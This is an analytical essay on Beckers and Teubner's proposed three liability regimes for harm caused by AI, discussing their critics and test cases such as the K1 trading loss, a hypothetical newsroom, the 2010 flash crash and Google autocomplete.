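# Criticisms of Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner's three liability regimes for AI

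## What Beckers and Teubner propose, and who has objected

Anna Beckers, a professor of private law at Maastricht University, and Gunther Teubner, an emeritus professor of private law and legal sociology at Goethe University Frankfurt, have proposed rules for deciding who pays when an artificial intelligence system causes harm and no human did anything wrong. Their answer depends on how the system works among people. When someone delegates a task to a single algorithm, that person should pay. When people and algorithms work together so closely that their contributions can't be separated, the members of the network behind them should pay. When many algorithms cause harm by reacting to one another, an industry-financed fund should pay. Beckers and Teubner set this out in *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence*, which Hart published in the winter of 2021–22. Lawyers and sociologists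 have argued over the scheme, and much of the argument predates the book and concerns work Teubner published alone.

### Four kinds of liability, and the gap

A loss stays with the person who suffers it unless the law has a reason to move it to someone else. Auer (2019) writes in *Rechtsfähige Softwareagenten* that damages are the exception in private law, and that most losses probably come about by what lawyers call accident and go uncompensated.

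Fault is the ordinary reason for liability. A person who breaches a duty of care, or a contract, pays for the harm that follows, and if everyone was careful the victim gets nothing. Vicarious liability makes a principal, such as an employer, pay for a wrong that a helper, such as an employee, committed while acting for it. The principal may be blameless, but the helper must have done something wrong. Section 278 of the German Civil Code contains a rule of this sort for contracts, and in the blog post *Digitale Rechtssubjekte*, Teubner (2019) takes it as a model for software.

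Strict liability does not require wrongdoing. It applies to things that are dangerous but useful enough for the law to permit, and the person responsible for such a thing pays for the harm it does. In return, Teubner notes, statutes of this type usually cover only certain injuries and exclude purely financial loss. Product liability makes the manufacturer liable for harm that a defective product causes.

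In *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct*, a Yale article that expands on arguments from the book, Beckers and Teubner (2023) argue that an algorithm can cause harm that existing liability rules do not cover. They begin with a real lawsuit. A Hong Kong investor lost over $20 million in February 2018 through a stop-loss order (an instruction to sell once the price falls to a set level) that came from an automated trading system called K1, and sued the broker for $23 million. Suppose that the broker, the programmers and the manufacturer had all met their legal duties. Fault liability would then fail because nobody was at fault. Product liability covers mistakes in programming, manufacture and monitoring, but a bad decision need not come from any of these. Strict liability would require a new statute, and Beckers and Teubner think it addresses the wrong danger anyway, since it suits machines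 that malfunction and K1's failure was a poor choice. Vicarious liability seems to fit best, but it requires a helper who can breach a duty, and existing law treats software as a tool.

Beckers and Teubner call this the responsibility gap. *Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme* (2024) supports the claim for German law with court decisions, including a Federal Court of Justice ruling on a failed traffic light, under which nobody is liable for a pure machine failure unless a human breached a duty. Teubner expects the gap to widen as firms hand more of their contractual work to software whose behaviour they can neither foresee nor influence.

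### From machine behaviour to legal rules

Many writers would close the gap with one rule for every kind of AI. Beckers and Teubner count Wendehorst and Bertolini among those who favour strict liability, Huberman and Lior among those who favour vicarious liability, and Solaiman and Lai among those who would make the algorithm an "e-person" that pays out of its own assets. Most of these works came out before the book, so they are alternatives to its proposal rather than responses to it. A legislator could instead write separate rules for lawnmowers, surgical robots and kitchen appliances. Beckers and Teubner object that such rules would reflect headlines and lobbying power. They ask why car makers should face strict liability while hospital patients go unprotected from algorithmic errors.

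Their middle course starts from a typology in *Machine Behaviour*, which Iyad Rahwan and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2019. It distinguishes the behaviour of individual machines, the collective behaviour of many machines, and the hybrid behaviour of machines and humans together. Beckers and Teubner adopt the three types but do not derive liability rules directly from them. They place the "socio-digital institution", a settled set of social expectations about how people use an algorithm, between technology and law. On this view, a trading program becomes an agent when people delegate decisions to it and treat its output as decisions taken on someone's behalf, not because of anything in its code.

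Beckers and Teubner match each type of behaviour to an institution and a risk. They pair individual behaviour with digital assistance, where the risk is that the person who delegates a task loses control of the decisions. They pair hybrid behaviour with the human-machine association, where the risk is that nobody can trace a collective decision to a member. The risk of collective behaviour is that people face the output of interconnected algorithms that they cannot talk to or steer.

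Beckers and Teubner draw on two sociological theories. Niklas Luhmann's systems theory holds that society consists of communications, not people, so an algorithm can take part in society if others can understand its output as a message. Actor-network theory, associated with Bruno Latour, describes humans and things as participants in one network of action. Beckers and Teubner take from it the word "actant", which they use for a single algorithm that carries out a delegated task. They use these theories because they think lawyers can learn about incentives from economic analysis but little about compensating victims.

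### The rules

The Yale article contains numbered rules for each regime. Vicarious liability applies when all of the following hold:

1. A person or organisation delegates a task to an algorithm.
2. The task requires autonomous decisions.
3. The algorithm acts wrongfully in a way that a programmer could not foresee or explain.
4. The act amounts to a breach of a duty of care in contract or tort.
5. The victim can prove that the act caused the damage.

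The operator, meaning the person or organisation that puts the system to use, then pays for financial loss as well as injury and property damage. The fourth condition separates this from strict liability, because the operator is not liable when an adviser program loses money lawfully. Beckers and Teubner call the operator "exclusively" liable in the sense that the manufacturer is not liable for the algorithm's wrong decision, since the operator accepted that risk by delegating the task. The manufacturer is still liable under product liability for its own mistakes.

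All this requires the algorithm to have limited legal capacity, meaning enough legal status to conclude contracts in the principal's name and to breach the principal's duties. It needs no assets or general rights. Auer attacks this limited capacity as neither necessary nor suitable.

Network liability (the Yale article uses the American term, enterprise liability) may apply if the conditions of vicarious liability are not met. It requires an unlawful decision that resulted from cooperation between humans and machines, whose activities are so intertwined that nobody can attribute the decision to one or the other. The victim can show that the collective decision caused the damage, but not that any individual action did. The producers, programmers, traders and human members of the human-machine hybrid are then liable. The victim claims primarily against the producer, as the hub of the network,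 and the producer can recover from the others according to their shares, which depend on economic benefit and control. Beckers and Teubner compare this to market-share liability, which arose in the United States in the 1980s to compensate people harmed by the drug diethylstilbestrol (García-Micó, *Anna Beckers & Gunther Teubner, Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence*). The algorithm has the status of a node in the network. Beckers and Teubner suggest that, in the longer run, the law might recognise the association itself as a legal person.

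It is not entirely clear whom the victim should sue. The numbered rules point to the producer, but elsewhere in the same article Beckers and Teubner make every node liable for its share and treat the primary liability of one central company as an exception. In their newsroom example, the defendant can be either the news organisation or the producer of the algorithm. Ochs (2025), describing the German edition in *Anna Beckers / Gunther Teubner, Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme*, writes that the victim may turn to any member of the association, which must pay first and seek contributions afterwards. These rules differ considerably in their effect on claimants and on small firms in the network.

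Where neither of the other regimes applies, a victim can recover only from a fund or insurance, and only if interconnected algorithmic decisions breached a duty in contract or tort and together caused the damage. A regulatory agency administers the fund and decides on compensation. Firms in the sector pay in beforehand according to market share, and after a large loss the agency can call on those best able to remedy the damage. The model is the American Superfund for environmental damage, which also pays for cleaning up. The agency could likewise order firms to install firewalls, slow their systems down or, in extreme cases, switch them off. Under this regime, the algorithms are parts of a "risk pool", a set of connected activities whose boundaries the law draws. They have no legal personality and belong to no association. According to García-Micó, Beckers and Teubner would like a worldwide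 legal instrument but regard a European fund as more feasible.

So the Yale rules apply in a fixed order, from vicarious liability to network liability to the fund. Yet the Hart book has a section headed "No Priority for a Liability Regime", and the corresponding heading in the German edition is a question, "Vorrangregeln?" (rules of priority?). The two positions are compatible if the order is only a way of sorting cases. Network liability already excludes any case in which a court can attribute the decision to the algorithm, so a judge who works down the list expresses no preference among the regimes. Teubner had described the three solutions in much this way in *Digital Personhood*, an English summary of the solo work, where he said they could "exist side by side", each for its own situation. But sorting cases this way works only if a judge can tell the situations apart.

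### The texts and their critics

Teubner drew up the threefold scheme before working with Beckers. *Digitale Rechtssubjekte* (Teubner, 2018), an article in the German private law journal *Archiv für die civilistische Praxis*, distinguishes the risks of autonomy, of association and of networks, and proposes a separate legal status for each. The journal *Ancilla Iuris* published a version in the same year.

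A short version appeared on *Verfassungsblog*, a German legal blog, on 30 September 2019 and opened a debate. Auer replied the same day, the legal sociologist Alfons Bora replied on 1 October, and a philosophical response appeared on 2 October. The joint book followed, then the Yale article in 2023 and the German edition from Suhrkamp in 2024. According to its imprint, the German edition is a heavily revised and updated translation. It adds ChatGPT as a fifth test case, and its first chapter now addresses fault, strict and product liability as well as the e-person.

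These dates affect which criticisms still apply. In 2019 Teubner presented the human-machine association as an untried alternative, and he proposed risk pools with compulsory members but did not mention an agency or market shares. The later texts with Beckers add network liability and explain how the fund would work. The first regime changed much less. Both the blog post and the Yale rules include a software agent with limited legal capacity and make the operator liable for its wrongful decisions. A 2019 objection to that idea therefore applies fairly well to the book, but an objection that the other two regimes are vague would have to be argued afresh against the newer text.

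Auer's criticism does apply to the book, although it addresses Teubner alone. It deals first with legal status and then with whether new liability rules are needed. Auer argues that a victim's lack of compensation after an accident doesn't show that anyone ought to pay, and that courts can in any case sharpen the duties of the people who program and deploy software. Supporters of strict or product liability also doubt the need for three regimes, but they accept that victims should have a remedy and think a simpler one would do. They therefore oppose a general position that the book shares with other writers.

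The philosophical response, *Digitale Rechtssubjekte, Handlungsfähigkeit und Verantwortung aus philosophischer Sicht* (Verfassungsblog, 2019), also concerns Teubner's solo article, which it calls pathbreaking. It examines the concepts of agency and responsibility that underlie the legal proposals, so it is also relevant to legal status.

Critics are friendlier to the sociological premises. Bora (2019), in *Kommunikationsadressen als digitale Rechtssubjekte*, finds limited legal capacity highly plausible in all three of Teubner's forms. However, he would speak of different modes of autonomy rather than degrees, as Teubner does, because degrees imply a scale that someone would have to construct. He also doubts the word "action" for networks of algorithms, because it implies an actor and the difficulty is that there is none to find. Bora shares Teubner's systems theory and is thanked for discussions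 in the preface to the German edition, so his support comes from within the same school.

None of these critics argues at length that the three kinds of case cannot be separated. Ochs, a sociologist at the University of Kassel, comes closest, remarking that Beckers and Teubner rely on two theories that contradict each other.

That remark comes from an otherwise warm review. Ochs calls the German edition exciting and convincing, but warns that it takes some appetite for legal detail. Ochs thinks the selective use of theory need not trouble lawyers, because it still seems to produce a coherent liability framework. García-Micó's review of the English edition, in the *European Review of Private Law*, contains no objections and concludes that the rules "clearly strike a good balance between compensation, innovation, and prevention". But the review is about three pages long and mostly summary,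 and García-Micó does not test the rules on a difficult case.

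## The robo-adviser: does an algorithm need legal capacity?

Beckers and Teubner use the K1 lawsuit to argue that an algorithm needs limited legal capacity. The investor was Samathur Li Kin-kan, a property tycoon, and the broker was Raffaele Costa, whose firm Tyndaris managed money from Monaco. According to Bloomberg's *‘Captain Magic’ Clashes With Tycoon Over $5 Billion Hedge Fund*, Tyndaris sued first, for $3 million in unpaid fees, and Li's investment company countersued for $23 million, claiming that Costa had overpromised what K1 could do.

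The law firm Simmons & Simmons summarises the pleadings in *AI-powered investments* (2019). Li's company wanted a fund that would trade without human intervention, and so without emotion or bias. K1 was to read news and social media, predict the mood of the market and produce trading signals. Live trading began in December 2017, the notional sum invested peaked at $2.5 billion, and the account lost about $22 million in all.

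Most of that was lost in one day. Financial Advisor's *Who to Take to Court When a Robot Loses Your Fortune* reports that on the morning of 14 February 2018, K1 placed an order with Goldman Sachs for $1.5 billion of futures on the S&P 500 share index. US inflation then came in higher than expected, the index fell, and a stop-loss set at 1.4 percent sold the position at a loss of $20.5 million. The index recovered within hours. Li's lawyers called the stop-loss threshold "crude and inappropriate".

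The two sides disagreed about whether K1 or humans were supposed to set that threshold. Li says he was told that K1 would recalculate it each day from factors such as volatility. Costa denies this and says he told Li that humans would set it. A man named Mattes, whom the reporters interviewed about K1's design, said the system was never meant to set stop-losses, only to signal when to enter, leave or change a position.

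Simmons & Simmons expected a trial in mid-2020 unless the parties settled. It is unclear how the suit ended, and the Yale article reports no outcome. Neither side's case depended on K1 being an actor. The misrepresentation issue concerned what Costa told Li, and the other disputed issues included whether Tyndaris had tested K1 properly and acted as a prudent manager. Simmons & Simmons thought a defendant might one day argue that an AI system's independent decision breaks the chain of causation, but doubted that the argument would persuade a court soon.

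### From K1's order to Costa's liability

Beckers and Teubner begin with Costa's own conduct. Li needs no new theory if he can prove that Costa breached the duties of an investment intermediary. Otherwise, his claim depends on K1. If Costa contracted to manage Li's portfolio and delegated the task to K1, then K1's stop-loss order was, in their view, an unlawful decision, and Costa must answer for the breach because K1 was performing Costa's contract.

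Current law blocks this because K1 lacks the legal capacity that Beckers and Teubner call "mandatory" for this kind of liability. They think courts could grant it, as courts have done for certain associations of people.

None of the critics tests this reasoning on the facts of the trade, and the facts fit it poorly. Beckers and Teubner don't say which duty K1 breached. Losing money is not a breach, as they insist when they reject strict liability because it would also cover lawful losses. Li's best candidate for a breach is the crude stop-loss threshold. But vicarious liability under the Yale rules requires a wrongful act that a programmer could not foresee or explain, and anyone can foresee and explain a rule to sell after a fall of 1.4 percent. If humans set the level, K1 made no stop-loss decision. K1's decision to buy was harder to predict, but to show that it was a breach, Li would have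 to show that a careful manager would not have bought before the inflation figures moved the market.

The rules would fit much better if K1 had set the threshold by machine learning, as Li says he was promised. K1 is therefore more useful as a hypothetical than as proof that courts already face a responsibility gap.

### Does communication make software an actor?

Nobody on the other side answers Auer by name. Her article quotes and attacks Teubner's blog post, so the post cannot be a reply to it. Bora does not mention her, and the Yale article does not cite her. Readers have to infer their answers from arguments made for other purposes.

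Teubner writes that software agents "actually" appear as actors, and appeals to systems theory, actor-network theory and the philosophy of information. Auer objects to the word "actually", because modelling software as an actor doesn't make it one. The models in these theories are meant to show that familiar boundaries, such as the one between persons and things, are constructions.

Teubner's answer depends on the systems-theory concept of communication, which has three parts: information, an utterance that conveys it, and someone's understanding of it as an utterance. If a user takes a program's output as a message with content, all three are present, and user and program form a social system. Teubner compares this with a company, which he sees as a chain of messages rather than a group of people. The chain includes a description of itself, and others attribute actions to the entity described.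 He thinks society can attribute actions to software in the same way, whatever the software's inner properties.

Bora supports him with work by the sociologist Florian Muhle, who treats a "person" as a bundle of expectations that communication produces, not as a human body. Bora adds a test from linguistics. Words like "I" and "you" are "shifters", because they refer to someone different when the speaker changes. If software takes its turn in an exchange and these words shift reference accordingly, it can serve as an address for communication, whether or not it has a will.

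This meets Auer's objection if "actor" means only something that people treat as one. People do talk about software this way. Li complained to Costa that K1 was taking adverse movements "on the chin", as Financial Advisor reports. He could describe K1 as an actor and still hold a human responsible, so the way people talk about software does not settle who or what should have legal status.

Bora himself does not go as far as Teubner. He doubts that a network's operations should be called "action", and so he compares legal attribution to the vanishing point in a perspective drawing, because the law constructs a point at which to stop tracing causes and responsibilities. He would recognise algorithms as "ultimate communicative addresses" rather than as actors. This position is easier to defend against Auer, but it means that the law chooses the address, and it could choose the operator instead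 of the algorithm.

### From communication to legal status

Even if software communicates, Auer sees no reason why it must have legal status. Product liability applies to a manufacturer whatever its legal form, and making a body liable does not give it legal capacity. If every genuine social system had to be a bearer of rights, ecosystems and communities of plants and animals would have to be bearers of rights too. She would prefer legal capacity for forests, ponds and mudflats.

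Beckers and Teubner have an answer to the objection about ponds. On their account, status follows social role, and an algorithm receives limited legal capacity only where it acts as someone's assistant. That role requires delegation as well as communication, and nobody delegates tasks to a pond. Their argument leaves open why a role should call for a legal status when a liability rule might be enough.

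Teubner's criterion for status is "decision under uncertainty". Software meets it, and so acts autonomously in the legal sense, if it must choose between alternatives, must do so by optimising several criteria, and behaves in a way that its programmer can neither predict nor explain but only correct afterwards. (Auer mistakenly reports that the decisions can't be corrected afterwards, but this doesn't affect her objection.) Auer replies that Teubner's criterion describes a technical risk like those in construction planning or road traffic, whereas autonomy in private law is the ability to arrange one's own affairs responsibly by legal means, for instance by making binding contracts. In her view, software doesn't gain this ability by gradually becoming cleverer.

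Teubner would say that the law has to draw its own line between reactive and autonomous behaviour to suit its purpose, which here is to deal with people who hand over decisions they can't control. He also answers his opponents' appeal to human dignity by arguing that if delegating decisions to algorithms offends against dignity, the law should ban the practice rather than allow it and pretend that nobody delegated anything. Auer sees nothing to ban, because only humans make autonomous decisions in her legal sense of the term.

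They use one word for two things. Teubner's criterion is a plausible trigger for liability, because it picks out the cases in which a victim will struggle to prove a programmer's fault. It is a weaker ground for legal status, because its third part describes what the programmer doesn't know, and that ignorance doesn't give K1 any affairs of its own to arrange.

### The analogy with human agents

The next step is to treat software like a human representative who makes contracts for someone else. A representative makes his own declaration of will in the principal's name, and German law traditionally expects him to be aware that it is legally binding. Software has no such awareness. Teubner answers that the Federal Court of Justice has already replaced this psychological requirement with two objective ones: others may understand the conduct as a binding declaration, and the person making it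 should have realised this. He thinks a programmer can translate knowledge of such norms into code.

Auer compares Teubner's argument to Baron Münchhausen pulling himself out of the swamp by his own hair. An analogy must start from a relevant similarity, here a declaration by the agent, but Teubner infers that declaration from the need for the analogy. Making the test objective doesn't help, she argues, because there is no social norm of reading a program's output as the program's own declaration. She seems to be right, because although an objective test can show that a binding declaration exists, a customer who receives an automatic order confirmation may well take it as the seller's declaration rather than the program's.

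Auer's remaining objection is that liability does not deter software. The law discourages a representative from exceeding his authority by making him personally liable, and an employer who pays for a helper's mistake may be able to recover the money from the helper. Auer asks why anyone would program a machine to respond to liability when they could program it in advance not to break the rules.

Part of this argument doesn't apply to Teubner's proposal, under which the software has no assets and pays nothing, so any incentive acts on the operator. Programming compliance in advance also works better for some duties than for others. A programmer can cap the size of K1's orders, which would prevent many unauthorised trades. A rule against imprudent trades is much harder to write, and a firm uses a system like K1 because it cannot specify the right trades itself. Auer is still right that the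 usual reasons for holding a human agent personally liable don't apply to software.

Catrin Misselhorn, a philosopher who took part in the same debate on Verfassungsblog, distinguishes agency from responsibility in a general article for the Konrad Adenauer Foundation. Misselhorn accepts that autonomous machines are morally relevant agents in a restricted sense and that people can delegate decisions to them, but holds that the machines do not take responsibility, partly because they lack free will. Misselhorn also accepts that there can be a responsibility gap, where neither the programmer nor the user is fully responsible. Beckers and Teubner could agree with nearly all of this, since in their scheme the algorithm decides and the operator pays. The view fits less well with their talk of algorithmic "misconduct", unless that word means only that the output fell short of an objective standard.

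### Agents without personhood, and tools

*A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* (Huberman, 2021) reaches nearly the same result without giving the machine legal personality. Huberman calls autonomous machines "pure legal agents". Their acts can have legal consequences for the people who deploy them, but the machines hold no rights and owe no duties. On this view, a machine commits a tort if its outward behaviour falls below the standard of care expected of a reasonable person in the circumstances. The deployer is then liable if the tort is connected to the characteristic risks of the deployment.

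Agency normally requires the agent's consent and loyalty to the principal. Huberman argues that both requirements exist because human agents have interests of their own that might conflict with the principal's. A machine deployed only for someone else's purposes has no interests of its own, so the requirements are redundant for it.

Huberman also gives a reason for vicarious liability that doesn't depend on deterring the agent. In the American case *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States*, a drunken Coast Guard seaman turned some wheels on the wall of a drydock for no apparent reason, and the ship fell and damaged the dock. Nobody could have foreseen this particular act, but the government had to pay because damage by seamen crossing the dock was a risk of running ships. If vicarious liability is about the risks of an enterprise, Auer's point that threats don't deter software matters much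 less. However, Huberman's theory is meant for common-law torts, and Auer is writing about German law.

Seng and Tan (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, think the law needs neither personhood nor agency. They treat software as the instrument of whoever uses it, so its acts are the user's acts. If someone trains a dog to fetch beer from a shop on credit, the owner must pay for the beer, and no one supposes the dog is a legal agent. Courts have long treated machines similarly. In 1933 an American court held that a coin-operated gas dispenser had made a sale without any human taking part, and an English court later found that a car park's ticket machine had made a contract for the garage.

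They also see practical problems with making software an agent. A human agent who exceeds her authority breaks an implied promise to the other party that she had it. A program can't sensibly make such a promise, and if its owner has to honour it, the owner ends up as both principal and agent. It also isn't always clear what the agent is, since a program may consist of several others. In K1's case, the agent could be the part that predicted sentiment, the whole trading system, or whatever applied the stop-loss.

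Seng and Tan support their view by claiming that existing AI is narrow and cannot solve a wide range of new tasks. They wrote this in 2021, and it doesn't describe today's general-purpose models. The instrument view doesn't depend on this claim, because even a very capable tool can be used for someone else's purposes.

The view works well for making contracts, where the only question is whom the software binds, but it is much less clear how it applies to harm. If K1's order counts as Costa's act, a court still has to decide whether the act was wrongful. It could ask whether Costa took proper care in choosing and supervising K1, which would again leave Li facing the responsibility gap. It could instead ask whether a prudent manager would have placed the order, which would make Costa liable on nearly the same terms as under vicarious liability. Or it could follow the official comments on an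 American model law on electronic transactions, quoted by Seng and Tan, under which whoever employs a tool is responsible for the results. Applied to trading losses, that rule would produce the unlimited liability that Beckers and Teubner fear.

Learning software also fits the instrument view less easily. In a Singapore case about erroneous cryptocurrency trades, the trial judge looked to the programmer's state of mind because the trading system was "largely deterministic". Simmons & Simmons note that the answer could differ where software operates independently of its programmers. The American model law's drafters likewise expected that courts might have to reconsider if programs came to act autonomously.

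### Does vicarious liability require a legally capable agent?

Teubner wrote in 2019 that software can be a helper in performing a contract only if it has legal capacity, and the Yale article says much the same. Neither text shows why legal capacity is necessary. Beckers and Teubner argue that a relationship between principal and agent presupposes social agency on both sides. But social agency is a sociological idea, and Auer disputes the step from it to legal capacity.

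For Costa to be vicariously liable, K1 must have acted for him, its conduct must have fallen below some standard, and that failure must have harmed Li. A court can apply each of these tests to a thing that has no rights or duties. In contract, the duty to manage Li's money belongs to Costa, and Beckers and Teubner themselves describe K1 as breaching the principal's obligations. This answers the objection that a wrong is a breach of duty and so only something with duties can commit one.

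Tort is harder, because an employer is normally liable only if the employee committed a tort, which means the employee must have owed the victim a duty. Under Huberman's comparison, the court avoids this difficulty by asking whether the same behaviour would have been wrongful in a reasonable person. This changes the traditional rule, but it doesn't require K1 to have any legal capacity.

Teubner's best argument for liability is also compatible with regarding K1 as a thing. If Costa had used a human portfolio manager, he would have had to pay for that person's breaches, so he should not escape liability by giving the same task to software. Teubner calls this equal treatment. It only requires comparing what the software did with what a human helper would have been obliged to do.

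So vicarious liability does not logically require a legally capable agent, though a particular legal system may require one. Seng and Tan point out that the American *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the common law, requires an agent to be a person able to hold rights and owe duties, which excludes computers. A court or legislature that wanted to make Costa liable could give software some capacity or create an exception to the requirement.

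Beckers and Teubner have some reason to prefer the first course. One concept would cover both the contracts that software makes and the duties it breaches, and courts have extended legal capacity before. But their rule on who pays would work equally well with the exception. The exception would instead weaken Teubner's wider thesis, since in 2019 he described limited legal subjectivity as the core of his proposal. K1's new status would not help Li either way, because he would still have to show that its order fell below the standard of a prudent manager.

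## The newsroom, the flash crash and Google autocomplete: can the three kinds of case be told apart?

K1 was a single program working for a single firm, and Beckers and Teubner expect such cases to become a minority. In the German edition they argue that people and algorithms already act together more often than algorithms act alone, and that links among algorithms will multiply. Network liability and the fund would then have to cover most of the harm, and courts would need a reliable way to choose between them.

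### The newsroom

The newsroom example is partly fictional. Beckers and Teubner start from the Panama Papers, an investigation in which an international consortium of journalists used software to mark, sort and select relevant texts from an enormous number of documents about illegal tax practices. The journalists worked closely with the software. Beckers and Teubner then imagine that the investigation accuses people or companies who had no part in the scheme, even though the software ran as its programmers intended and the journalists carefully checked its output.

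In their chapter for Heinlein and Huchler's *Künstliche Intelligenz, Mensch und Gesellschaft* (2024), they add that algorithms also ranked and filtered the published stories. The false accusation could come from the software, a journalist, or the way the two worked together, and existing law has no rule for a mistake that comes from the cooperation.

Beckers and Teubner would attribute the accusation to the hybrid as a collective actor, so the victim would not need to separate the contributions. They would then hold the network's members liable, because the members built the hybrid, control it at least indirectly and profit from it. This relies on the idea that a group can do wrong even if each member behaved correctly, for which they cite David Copp's work on collective moral autonomy.

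Suppose a court awards a wrongly accused businesswoman €900,000. The software's producer pays her in full, then claims contributions from the other members according to their economic benefit and control. The figures below are invented and leave out the individual journalists, who are also liable under the rules.

| Member | Benefit | Control | Average | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News organisation | 70% | 30% | 50% | €450,000 |
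| Producer | 20% | 60% | 40% | €360,000 |
| Contractor who adapted the software | 10% | 10% | 10% | €90,000 |

The producer recovers €540,000. The simple average is an assumption, because the Yale rules name the two criteria without weighting them. The producer would bear €180,000 if only benefit counted and €540,000 if only control counted. The rules also don't settle what happens if the contractor is bankrupt. Presumably the producer loses the contractor's €90,000, since it has already paid the victim.

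The editions differ on whom she should sue. As García-Micó describes the English edition, the court holds liable whoever has control and benefits most, usually the manufacturer. In this example nobody fits, because the news organisation benefits most and the producer has the most control. The German edition avoids this problem by letting her sue any member, a rule Beckers and Teubner call a "one-stop shop".

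### Proving that nobody can be singled out

Network liability requires that nobody can attribute the decision to either the human or the algorithm. It is odd to ask a claimant to show this, because she was not in the newsroom and the records belong to the people she is suing.

Those people also have reasons to keep poor records. If the software alone made the mistake, the news organisation pays the whole €900,000 as operator under vicarious liability. If a careless employee made it, the news organisation will normally pay as employer. If nobody can tell which happened, it ends up paying €450,000 in the example. The producer would prefer a log showing that its software made a wrong decision, as long as the log doesn't also reveal a defect. None of the critics has raised this problem. A court could presume against a party that failed to keep records, but the Yale rules don't include this presumption.

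The one-stop shop also helps here, because the businesswoman can sue the news organisation, argue both theories and win under either. Whether the case involves an actant or a hybrid then matters only to the defendants, when they divide the damages. Under the producer-first rule, she could sue the producer and lose because the software turned out to have made the decision alone.

It is also unclear whether "cannot be attributed" means that the evidence is missing or that no individual decision exists. Beckers and Teubner (2023), in *Human–algorithm hybrids as (quasi-)organizations*, lean towards the second reading, arguing that human and algorithmic actions are so intertwined that no linear connection remains between them and what the collective does. Yet a good log might show that the software linked the businesswoman's company to the scheme and that an editor accepted the link an hour later.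 Both steps were reasonable on the information available, and both contributed to the harm.

Read literally, the rules would then give her no compensation. Vicarious liability fails because the software breached no standard of care. Network liability fails because it applies only where causal links between the individual actions and the damage cannot be established, and here they can be established from the log. Beckers and Teubner surely don't intend this result, and they could avoid it by dropping the causal condition and asking only whether the combined decision was unlawful.

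### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares plunged and investors lost billions. The US Department of Justice blamed a trader, Navinder Sarao, for "spoofing". His program allegedly placed false orders so that other programs would follow, and he then traded the opposite way at a profit. Investigators found that the spoofing helped set off the crash. Beckers and Teubner, relying on the legal scholar Yesha Yadav, think that most of the damage came from high-frequency trading programs that were so alike that they reinforced one another's moves. They write in the German chapter that nobody could establish where among all these operations the unlawful act had taken place.

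Beckers and Teubner would put the fund for cases like the flash crash under the financial regulators and finance it with a fairly small market access fee on the users and producers of trading algorithms. The regulators' power to order preventive changes matters a good deal, because a fee based on market share does little for safety. A firm with a tenth of the market pays a tenth of the fees, however risky its programs are.

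The flash crash fits poorly with a footnote in the Yale article that assigns any case of human involvement to vicarious or network liability, because Sarao was clearly involved. Beckers and Teubner answer by distinguishing the trigger from the immediate cause. They argue that Sarao acted from outside, while the crash consisted of operations too fast for anyone to interrupt. On this reading, "human involvement" means taking part in the harmful operations, not just starting them. This is a reasonable defence of the example, though the footnote needs rewording. It also leaves Sarao's own liability open. The rules bar claims on the fund when vicarious or network liability applies but don't mention ordinary fault, so investors could perhaps sue Sarao and claim from the fund as well. They also don't settle whether the fund could then recover the money from him.

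The requirement of a breach causes more trouble. Beckers and Teubner don't want the fund to compensate investors for normal volatility, so they would open it only if interconnected algorithms broke a trading regulation or another rule of conduct. But duties normally belong to someone, and the fund is for cases in which a court can't identify anyone. The obvious breach in 2010 was Sarao's. If it opens the fund, investors recover because a human broke the law. If it doesn't count, only the programs are left, and Beckers and Teubner themselves say that these acted correctly as individuals. It is hard to see which rule the programs broke, and without a breach the fund would stay closed in the case that Beckers and Teubner use to justify it.

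No published critic makes this objection, and there may be an answer to it. Beckers and Teubner attribute the wrongful act to the risk pool, so a regulator could write a rule for the pool, such as a limit on how far prices may fall in five minutes. But whether the pool broke that rule would depend only on the size of the crash. The fund would become insurance against big crashes, and Beckers and Teubner would lose the distinction they wanted between unlawful losses and volatility.

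### Two theories of where technology belongs

Ochs (2025) objects to the theory behind the regimes for crowds and hybrids. To explain crowds, Beckers and Teubner follow systems theory and treat technology and society as categorically separate. On this view, connected algorithms process information without communicating, so they lie "outside" society. To explain hybrids, they rely on actor-network theory, which denies this separation. Ochs concludes that their use of social science is sometimes rather selective and risks becoming inconsistent.

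Ochs still finds the legal scheme coherent, and excuses the inconsistency because Beckers and Teubner are applying social theory, not developing it. Ochs suggests that sociologists might take the selectiveness as a prompt to rework their inherited theories just as boldly.

This seems right for easy cases but too generous for hard ones, because the theories also help draw the line between the regimes. A follower of Latour could describe the flash crash as one network of Sarao, the exchange, the trading firms and their programs, which sounds like a hybrid. Someone who starts from systems theory would first ask whether the programs communicated with people at all. The answer affects whether particular firms or a whole industry must pay, and a judge can't reach it by using both theories at once.

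Beckers and Teubner defend the mixture as "transversality", the principle that law should draw on several disciplines. They also offer a test that a judge could apply without having read Luhmann or Latour. A case involves a hybrid if people and algorithms interact closely, and a crowd if there is no two-way communication between them and people merely feel the effects. The newsroom is clearly a hybrid by this test, but the flash crash is less clearly a crowd, because spoofing works only if other programs treat the false orders as signals and respond to them.

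### Autocomplete

Google's autocomplete suggests words to finish a search as someone types. If it adds "fraud" to a person's name, it can damage that person's reputation even though no employee chose the word.

García-Micó gives autocomplete as an example of interconnectivity, in which linked algorithms affect people who have no say in what the algorithms do. The Yale article instead treats it as a case of digital assistance with a "massive potential to violate fundamental rights", and cites the book's discussion in support. Beckers and Teubner's description of their own case deserves more weight than a reviewer's.

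The disagreement is still understandable. The English edition's table of contents, as the bookseller Schweitzer Online gives it, names a regime beside the robo-adviser, the newsroom and the flash crash, but the heading for the last case is only "Finale: Google Autocomplete". The German edition doesn't name a regime in that heading either.

The facts of the autocomplete case fit more than one of the three kinds. Google delegates the choice of words to software, which points to an actant. If the suggestions also reflect what many people have searched for, nobody may be able to separate the human contribution from the algorithm's, which points to a hybrid. García-Micó's reading is plausible if several algorithms produce the suggestions together. Google would pay alone under vicarious liability, but under network liability it could try to recover part of the money from others. Under the fund,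 the victim would apply to an agency, and the rest of the industry would share the cost.

Even reading autocomplete as an actant needs care, because Beckers and Teubner treat user and operator as one role. Here the person typing the query is the user, but Google operates the system. Liability makes sense only if it falls on Google, since someone who types a name into autocomplete has hardly accepted the risk of whatever word it suggests.

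### How Beckers and Teubner defend the boundaries

The order of the Yale rules settles the autocomplete case fairly well. A judge considers vicarious liability first. If Google delegated the task and the software's suggestion breached a duty in a way that no programmer could foresee or explain, Google is liable, and the inquiry ends before the judge has to decide whether autocomplete also resembles a crowd. So when a case fits several descriptions, the order gives one regime priority over the others, although the English edition denies that any regime has priority.

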